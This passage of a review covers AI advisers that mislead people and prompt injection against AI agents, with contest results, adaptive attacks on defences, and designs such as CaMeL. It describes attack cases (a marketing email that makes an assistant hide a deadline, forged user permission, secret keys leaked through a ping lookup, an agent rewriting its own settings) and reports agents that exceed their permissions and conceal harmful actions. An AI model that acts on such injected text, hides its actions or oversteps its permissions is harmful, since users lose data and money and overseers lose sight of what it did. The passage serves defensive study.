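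Fan and colleagues varied the threshold and the accuracy of both the person and the AI, and report that the best number of attacks changed only slightly with the AI's accuracy. It is still plausible that spaced attacks work better, and the trivia game results fit the idea that mistakes reduce trust. But neither experiment with people compared spaced attacks with consecutive ones.

The advisers in all this work gave only an answer. An AI that can argue for its answer has another way to influence people. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies attacks that work through a language model's explanations.

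### Brain signals as a second opinion

People who follow bad advice may still notice something that contradicts it. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tried to recover that information from brain activity. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and caps that recorded electrical signals from the scalp. They watched the view from a simulated drone and had about two and a half seconds to say whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker over the object was red if an AI classified it as a target and blue if it didn't. The participants knew the AI could be wrong. Afterwards they rated their confidence.

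For each person, the researchers trained a classifier to turn the brain signals around the moment the marker appeared into a verdict of its own, with a confidence score. They then combined the recordings into imaginary teams, using every possible group of two, four, six or eight. The individual judgments and brain signals are therefore real, but the teams are simulated, and the members never met or spoke. These are the results for teams of eight in the harder, night-time version of the task:

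| Method of deciding | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 43.5% | 84.5% |
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Brain signals only | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Brain signals and stated confidence | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best individual in the team | 82.6% | 91.0% |

The AI seems to have been wrong on about 17% of these trials, since majority voting was 99% accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, voting did not help. Majority voting improves on individual accuracy only if the voters are usually right, and the AI had pushed most of them towards the same mistake. If eight people were each right 43.5% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be correct only about 36% of the time.

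Baker and colleagues argue that the eyes and visual areas of the brain registered the object correctly even in people who followed the wrong marker. The most useful signals appeared about 0.27 seconds after the marker did, in areas that process vision. The evidence that the method would protect a real team is thin. Simulating 11.7 million team decisions does not make up for having only 17 participants. The classifier's verdicts also appear to include trials it was trained on, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The researchers had hoped the method would beat the best individual, and it did not, although a real team may not know in advance who that is. In teams of two, the method was 81% accurate overall, compared with 85% for the participants' own votes.

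The AI's mistakes were also fixed in advance, so it did not respond to the participants or save its mistakes for moments of high trust, although Baker and colleagues call this deception. As with radiologists, a simpler safeguard to test first would be to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. The drone task didn't allow this because the marker and its colour appeared at the same time.

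### Decoy tasks

*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI that classifies their photographs, and a human analyst who handles uncertain cases. An enemy could turn any of them against the team by hacking the robots over their wireless links, hiding a backdoor in the AI, or manipulating or bribing the analyst. The main idea is to occasionally give members a task to which the team already knows the answer. This would provide some of the feedback that trivia players get after every round, when they find out whether their adviser was right.

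A command centre, which the scheme assumes is secure, gives each member a trust score:

T = (N_C + 10) / (N + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

N is the number of tasks the member has completed, N_C is the number of those whose result matched the consensus, and t is time. If T falls below 0.3, the centre gives the member a decoy task. A robot has to photograph an object that the centre has planted, an AI has to deal with a simulated false detection, and an analyst has to classify an image that others have already checked. A member that passes regains full trust. If it fails, the centre reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst while a standby fills in.

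Wan and colleagues simulated all of this, including the analyst. At the highest rate of attack, a team with no defences completed fewer than 10% of its missions. DASH completed about 80% according to the paper's abstract, 70% according to its results and 60% according to its conclusion, so its advantage is large but of uncertain size. The most informative comparison is with a version with the same trust scores and information sharing but no decoys. At a moderate rate of attack, with all members at their most vulnerable, DASH completed over 80% of missions and the version without decoys about 60%. Decoys and repairs raised DASH's costs by 20–30% according to the conclusion, and by about 50% in the most vulnerable setting.

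The trust score looks far too forgiving to catch an adviser like the one in the trivia game. Suppose that adviser was right in 7.5 of the first ten rounds, its average, and then wrong in all fifteen of the rest. Counting right answers as matches and ignoring the small effect of time, its score would be

(7.5 + 10) / (25 + 10) = 0.5

This is well above 0.3, so the centre would never have issued a decoy. Even a new member that was wrong every time would need 24 tasks to fall below the threshold. The paper also mentions testing analysts periodically, and decoys sent regardless of trust seem much more promising. If an adviser lies on 20% of its tasks and can't recognise decoys, ten decoys will expose it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

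An adviser that lies only when the stakes are high is harder to catch, because the decoys would have to look high-stakes too. The simulation did not include attackers who try to recognise decoys, or honest analysts who fail a decoy because they are tired. The scheme would replace a tired analyst as readily as a bribed one.

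## A public contest to hijack AI agents

In the trivia game, the attacker controlled the AI adviser. An outsider can also turn someone else's AI against its user just by writing text that the AI will read. *AI agents*, which carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, are especially exposed because they read a lot of text by strangers and can act on it. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in that text to make the agent act against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest in which 464 people tried this on 13 models.

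### A marketing email that hides a deadline

In one of the contest's scenarios, a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The inbox contains a message about a critical deadline and a marketing email from the attacker. The marketing email includes instructions for the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary, sees no unread message about the deadline, and may well miss the deadline.

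An ordinary mail program can't make this mistake, because it displays messages without following them. A language-model assistant receives the user's request and the contents of the emails as one long text. Developers mark which part came from whom and train the model to give the user priority, but this training is imperfect, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it. The attack consists of ordinary writing, so it requires no gradients and often little technical skill.

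Researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection. In *direct* prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's rules.

### The rules of the Arena

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the contest with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for jobs such as online shopping, healthcare or controlling a home. In 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The attacker could write one piece of text that an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email, a product review or a code comment, to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action. The agent then had one turn, in which it could use its tools several times before giving its final answer.

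A successful attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it. A program checked for the harm by comparing the agent's actions with the target action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it hid the attack, and each score had to be above 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, two used only the language model, and seven used only the program. Because of those seven, the count of successes probably includes some attacks that nobody checked for concealment.

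Concealment matters because users tend to read only the final answer. Agents usually keep a record of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In the first section's chain, a concealed attack raises the probability that the person accepts the error to nearly 1, because the person sees nothing to object to.

Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt and could then submit the attempt to the judges. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so about 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked most often in the scenarios with everyday tools (4.8%) and least often in the software scenarios (2.5%), perhaps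 because the organisers had built the software scenarios from real transcripts that resembled the models' safety training.

Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on a difficult science test, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. That is plausible, but 13 models are too few to detect anything weaker than a fairly strong correlation.

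The headline rates leave out attacks that did harm without hiding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of these also satisfied the second judge. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions satisfied the second judge, which implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate. If an agent can send money or delete files, the larger number is more relevant, because an honest final answer may come too late to help.

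### How many attempts an attacker needs

If attempts were independent, the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, would put the chance of at least one success above one half once the number of attempts n exceeds

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

At 0.5% per attempt, the attacker needs 139 attempts for a better than even chance. At 8.5%, eight are enough.

The contest's results show that attempts were not independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in the 37 scenarios that count towards the published rates, which exclude a four-scenario pilot. If they had spread these attempts evenly and each had succeeded with probability 0.5%, they would have beaten the model in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in only 13. This comparison is rough because the attempts were not evenly spread, but some scenarios were evidently much harder than the average suggests.

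Later tests measured the effect of repetition directly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, taken from the model's system card, in which the developer reports its tests. TechFeed gives results for two newer Claude models on a different benchmark. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt success rate.

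| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances every time, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. We should expect this if targets differ in difficulty. Suppose that 47% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of ten, and none succeed in the other nine. The average success rate is 4.7%, but at least one of ten attempts at a randomly chosen scenario succeeds only about 10% of the time, because repeated attempts don't help in the other nine.

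For some models in the contest, successes came faster after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the average attempt is a poor measure of what the best attackers can do.

The 0.5% describes how hard it is to find a working attack. Once found, an attack works much more often. When the organisers reran attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half of them beat the same model again. An attacker can subscribe to the same product as the victim and make the first 139 attempts in private. Two emails to the victim might then be enough. A lockout after repeated failures would protect a bank's login page, but here it would not count the attempts made in private.

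Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because contestants had much more information than a real attacker would. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew the exact action to aim for and which tools the agent had already used. Someone sending a malicious email usually has to guess all of this. The organisers also asked providers to switch off the extra filters that some run around their models.

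Most models also ran without the option to write out their reasoning before answering. This may have raised the attack success rates, since Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with that option on. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had it on throughout and did worst.

"Upper bound" is reasonable as a claim about the effect of the attacker's knowledge, but it is a strong phrase for an average over the attempts of 464 people with very different skills. A skilled attacker might do better than 0.5%, and the figure doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several exchanges, which the contest excluded.

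### Attacks that carry over between models

The organisers took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. An attack's chance of working on a new model depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time.

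These transfer attacks did far better than the printed patterns that researchers tried on commercial cars, most of which failed. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. Together, they succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in how developers train language models to follow instructions, not in any particular product. Some of the transfer, though, happened because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

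The results suggest that attackers benefit from practising on the most robust model available. They also show how a defender's tests can miss weaknesses. A developer who tested a model like Claude Opus 4.5 only on the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL would record an attack success rate of zero, although other attacks in the same collection succeed against it more than half the time.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

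*The Attacker Moves Second* shows how misleading such tests can be. It examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The automated attacks worked by repeated revision. In one version, a language model wrote several texts, a program scored how close each came to the goal, and the model revised the best ones for another round. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

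The defences relied on four different ideas, and none of them held:

- *Extra instructions.* One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Another marks which text to trust. On a standard set of attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. Against the adaptive search, they were above 95%.
- *Training on known attacks.* Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported rate of 2% on the same standard set. The adaptive search raised it to 96%.
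- *Separate filters.* A second model looks for suspicious text. The search beat three of the four filters over 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- *Hidden checks.* A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. The search beat this 76% of the time without knowing about the second run, and 95% of the time when it knew the design.

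As with Gmail's private models, keeping the design secret gave little protection.

A fixed set of attacks misleads because it measures the wrong quantity. For a set S, the test gives

average over a in S of P(attack a succeeds)

whereas an attacker who is free to choose cares about

maximum over every a they can find of P(attack a succeeds)

A low average attack success rate is weak evidence that the maximum is low. Designers also know the standard attacks and often use them, or similar ones, to build the defence, in which case the test shows only that the defence blocks attacks it was built to block. In most of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still useful, but in security the attacker can switch to unfamiliar ones.

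The problem persists in commercial testing. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which all 720 injection attempts against Anthropic's coding agent failed, and a researcher's targeted attack that later succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

*The Attacker Moves Second* says less about the resources an attack needs. It deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and it gave the search access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker may not have. It argues that a defence isn't really secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness, but a company deciding whether to install a filter wants to know how much harder it would make an attack. The paper accepts that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and Gmail's secret key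 also helped mainly by making attacks harder.

### Injection rates in 2026

Newer models do much better on the tests that developers report. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are already somewhat dated, because Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

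In OpenAI's results, indirect injections succeed far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in tests from August, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. For GPT-6 Sol in October, the robustness scores in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) imply rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. If the tests are comparable, the success rate fell by four-fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones. One likely reason is that users rarely have a legitimate need to override the developer's rules, whereas emails and documents are full of requests that the agent ought to consider.

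The probability of a breach in practice depends on these percentages, but also on how many attacks arrive, how good they are, and what the agent can do once an attack has misled it. Even a small rate can matter for a widely used product. If agents read 10,000 injected messages and each has a 0.2% chance of working, about 20 will succeed.

For browser agents, no successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that limit assumes that future attacks will be drawn at random from the same kind of scenario, which they will not be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns of its alignment tests that an "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

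*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding problems, but it is common for a model to withstand existing tests until someone designs a different one.

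It is hard to measure how fast agents are improving at resisting attacks. In a coding environment in February, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. By June, adaptive attacks on coding were succeeding 2.09% of the time against the later Opus 4.8, and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026). The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 most likely reflects harder attacks or scenarios rather than a weaker model. A fair comparison over time requires the same attacks, but developers can learn to pass a fixed test. TechFeed reports that Anthropic retired its previous benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. For much the same reason, Dziemian and colleagues planned to hold the Arena every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

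### Will agents always be vulnerable?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better training can't remove the problem entirely, because whether an action is right depends on facts that the agent may be unable to check. One example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund only if the approval is real, but the wording is the same either way. Looking for hidden instructions therefore doesn't help, and ignoring everything in the email would block genuine refunds.

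They base this on *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which the appropriateness of an information flow depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same factors to an agent's actions. In their account, an attacker succeeds by supplying false information about one of these factors, such as a forged sender or an invented approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

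The formal version is short. Take two situations that look exactly the same to the agent, including everything it has managed to verify. The action is right in the first and wrong in the second. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability p in both. Therefore

P(acts in the attack) + P(refuses the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice is wrong every time in one of the situations.

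The proof is correct, but its practical importance depends almost entirely on how often such pairs occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem doesn't show that every agent will face such a pair, and that a reliable way to check the claim would remove the ambiguity. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but this prediction about how people will build and use agents could be wrong.

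The trade-off is also easier to manage than it appears from the formula. Suppose one in every hundred indistinguishable requests is false. For each hundred, acting on all of them allows one attack, and refusing all of them blocks 99 genuine requests. Acting is therefore better if an attack does less than 99 times as much damage as a wrongly refused request. Confirming that a document has arrived will often meet that condition, but paying a large invoice seldom will. The agent can check with someone before paying the invoice. Businesses already require a second confirmation for large payments because human employees can't tell a well-forged approval from a real one either.

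In the paper's main experiment, an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had permission only to read and summarise messages. The same model, acting as the attacker, wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply. It revised them after feedback, with up to 45 tries in each of 150 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4%. The unrevised emails it started from had succeeded in 0.67%. Without changes, the best emails also worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

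Some features of the experiment made the attacker's job easier. Any unauthorised reply counted as a success, even a polite acknowledgement. The assistant's instructions also told it to act autonomously and not to ask the user whether to send, which ruled out the most obvious check. The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as real permission. A mail system could detect the forgery by checking the user's sent folder for that message. The experiment shows that agents fail to distinguish real permission from false, which is a serious weakness, but better software could tell them apart in many of these cases.

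Attacks that were supposed to rely only on persuasion, without inventing the user's permission, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79% of the time on the older GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke the rule and invented permission anyway.

The argument also fits some of the Arena's scenarios poorly. There is hardly any honest reason for text in a marketing email to affect whether an agent tells the user about a contract deadline, so an agent that ignored all such requests would lose almost nothing. Dziemian and colleagues designed every target action to be clearly against the user's wishes. The failures in their contest are mostly ordinary mistakes that better models or tighter limits could prevent, and the falling rates of 2026 suggest that developers are preventing more of them. Progress on these mistakes may not carry over to the refund, which is a different kind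 of problem.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two filters on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The study also compared Meta SecAlign with the model it was built from. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of the emails that claimed permission, and SecAlign to 88%. The rates for neutral emails were almost as high, at 50% and 85%, so the bigger problem was that both models went beyond the user's request even without an attack.

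Agents exceeded their permissions much less often when the user stated the limits explicitly. In another test, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a request to write to someone outside the organisation, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also carried out fewer requests that went beyond its permission when it had seen the user's earlier, legitimate requests (7%) than when it had no history (30%).

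No attacker in these tests tried to get around the stated limit, so the zeros warrant as much caution as any other zero result. A limit that software enforces outside the model would be harder to bypass with persuasive text. For the marketing email, the software could prevent one message from changing how the assistant handles another. For the refund, it could hold the payment until the head of department confirms it, though this would briefly delay every honest claim.

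## The proposal to treat the model as untrusted

If payment software holds every refund until the head of department confirms it, a forged approval can fool the email assistant completely without costing the department anything. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) want developers to build entire agents on this principle, assuming that an attacker can mislead the model and enforcing limits in conventional software outside it. They still see value in training models to resist attacks, but they don't want security to depend on it, because determined attackers have kept getting past such training.

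Operating systems already treat programs as untrusted. A phone keeps every app out of other apps' files, so it can stop a game from reading a banking app's files without judging whether the game is trustworthy. Treating a model as untrusted also makes it less important to know why the model misbehaves. A rule that prevents a hijacked agent from emailing a customer list to a stranger works just as well on an agent that has misread its instructions.

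### Checking the agent's requests

The *trusted computing base* is the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For an agent, it includes the operating system, the *sandbox* that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, and the security policy, which states what the agent may do and where data may go. It also includes the *reference monitor*, software that checks each action the agent requests against the policy and allows or blocks it. The model is outside the trusted computing base. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can add to its permissions.

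Christodorescu and colleagues take five principles from older work on computer security. *Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs, so an assistant that summarises mail shouldn't be able to send any. *Tamper resistance* means attackers can't alter the trusted computing base, for example by having the agent edit the list of commands it may run. *Complete mediation* means every request goes through the reference monitor. *Secure information flow* limits where data may go after the agent has legitimately obtained it. The *human weak link* principle is to allow for human error, since users approve requests they don't understand, administrators write loose policies, and developers introduce bugs into the monitor.

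Many current agents don't follow these principles. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four popular agents that run on the user's own computer, including one designed for security and one that runs inside a protective wrapper. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. They also enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could probably bypass the limits. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, though Pirch and colleagues think well-known operating-system techniques would fix many of the problems.

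### A secret that must stay on the machine

Suppose a coding agent needs a database password from a settings file to run tests on a developer's laptop, but the password must never leave the laptop. An access rule can only allow or forbid reading the file. If the agent may read it and use the internet, malicious text on a web page can cause the agent to send the password out. Blocking suspicious websites isn't enough either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker can leak data in a plausible email if email is allowed.

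Information-flow control handles this by attaching a label to each piece of data. In the scheme that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a label can list the people who may read the data. If the agent produces z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who may read both x and y may read z. The monitor allows the agent to send z to a group of recipients Q only if

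Q ⊆ readers(z)

which means that everyone in Q must be on the list.

Here only the developer may read the password, but anyone may read the web page. The agent reads both and then writes a message, which only the developer may read because it could contain the password. The monitor lets the agent use the message in a test on the laptop but blocks the agent from sending it to a website. The monitor doesn't have to find the password in the message, so encoding or disguising the password doesn't help the attacker.

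The monitor would also block a harmless question to a support forum if the agent wrote it after reading the password. Nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a model's output, so the output has to take the strictest label of anything the model has read. In a long session, almost everything ends up restricted. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion and regard it as an open problem. One partial solution is to store the password in a variable. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the password, so its other messages remain unrestricted.

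Labels can also track whether data is trustworthy. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted web page is then labelled untrusted, and a policy can forbid payments based on it.

### Eleven attacks in hindsight

Christodorescu and colleagues apply the five principles to eleven attacks that security researchers had demonstrated on real products. They judge that all eleven violated secure information flow. The last column lists the other principles that their summary table gives for each attack.

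| Product or attack | What the attacker made the agent do | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hide private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Put its whole file system on a public web address | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | Send the user's later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
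| Amp | Change its own settings so that it could run malicious commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Run a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Print hidden codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Devin, secrets | Send secret keys to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
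| Cursor | Leak keys after reading a malicious work ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leak keys through an internet address lookup | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Paste a malicious command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

The Claude Code attack closely resembles the password example. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and then use ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Ping looks up a computer's address before contacting it. The attacker had the agent put the keys into the name it looked up, so the lookup delivered them. Anthropic's software required approval for many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly let ping run without approval. A monitor that tracked the keys would have blocked the lookup if its designers had remembered that lookups send data. People who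 overlook ping when deciding which commands need approval could make the same mistake when writing a policy. A safer design would block all outgoing traffic by default, including lookups.

The attack on Amp, a coding agent, has a simpler solution. Malicious text caused the agent to edit its settings file, either to add commands it could run without approval or to connect itself to the attacker's server. If the operating system had prevented the agent from changing that file, the attack would have failed even if the model had followed the malicious text.

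In this analysis, the researchers already knew how each attack worked when they chose the principles that would have stopped it, and they did not build or test a defence. Sorting the attacks also involves a lot of judgement, and for three of the eleven, the table and the text list different principles. In one of the Devin cases, Christodorescu and colleagues say the agent violated secure information flow by accepting instructions from an unknown source. By that standard every successful prompt injection is a violation, so it is not surprising that all eleven attacks count as violations. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper.

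Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unsolved. They suggest filtering the links Copilot produces and asking a person before it uses sensitive data, but they say these measures would give only partial protection.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a working system built on similar ideas. CaMeL uses two models. A planner receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planner's program.

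In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague called Julie. For a single CaMeL agent, the program might be:

```
applicants = query_database("all job applicants")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", applicants)
send_slack_message("Julie", summary)
```

Suppose one applicant's record contains an instruction to email all the data to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the summary. The program has no step for sending email, and the planner never reads the instruction. Researchers call this *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted data can't add steps to the plan.

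The attacker can still try to change the data those steps use. If the program looked up Julie's address in a document, the attacker might replace that address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to check CaMeL's plans before they run, describes how a policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call. A policy that lets only the hiring team read applicants' data would block the new address. It would not stop the applicant from getting the summary to describe them as the best candidate, because the policy controls where the summary goes and can't check whether it is true.

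In the Arena's marketing-email scenario, CaMeL would stop the attacker from marking the deadline message as read, because a plan to find urgent messages would not need that step. Whether the summary mentions the deadline would depend on the plan. If the quarantined model read the whole inbox at once, the marketing email could still cause it to leave out the deadline. If it assessed each message separately, the marketing email couldn't affect its assessment of the others.

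Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents can be insecure together even if each one uses CaMeL. In their test, one agent read a database of applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the data into its instructions to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole text as a trusted request, so a malicious instruction in the database made it add an email to the attacker. Their fix sends instructions and data separately, so no planner sees text from an untrusted source.

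They tested this on 949 combinations of task and attack for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix.

The interpreter also has flaws. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a password begins with A. If the value remains "no", the interpreter may label it harmless, although it reveals that the password does not begin with A. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version has the same flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that features of Python, the language CaMeL uses for its plans, make strong guarantees hard to prove.

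### Security gained and tasks lost

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 57 banking, messaging and travel tasks, using its inventors' code and policies. They tried a fixed attack and an adaptive one, in which a language model rewrote malicious text over six rounds using the success rates of earlier versions. For each model, the table shows the result of the more successful attack and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

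| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 0.8% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but it cut the average share of tasks completed from 73% to 37%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it prevented at most about one attack in a hundred and lowered the completion rate by 30 percentage points. The attacker didn't know which defence the agent was using, so these results don't rule out better attacks aimed at CaMeL's policies. But they are more reassuring than similar results for a filter, because rewording an attack can't add a step to a plan that the planner has already written.

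Models that plan better lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 multi-step professional tasks from an industrial benchmark. Using CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their fix for multiple agents lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. These agents had no data policies, so most of the loss probably came from having to plan before seeing any data. For example, if one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as normal.

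Some newer designs give up a little security to complete more tasks. ROPE, which shares several authors with *AutoDojo*, lets the agent plan as it goes but blocks a tool call if a sensitive value, such as a payee's account, comes from untrusted content. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the task completion rate by 7 percentage points, compared with 40 for CaMeL, but up to 6.4% of attacks succeeded.

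### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

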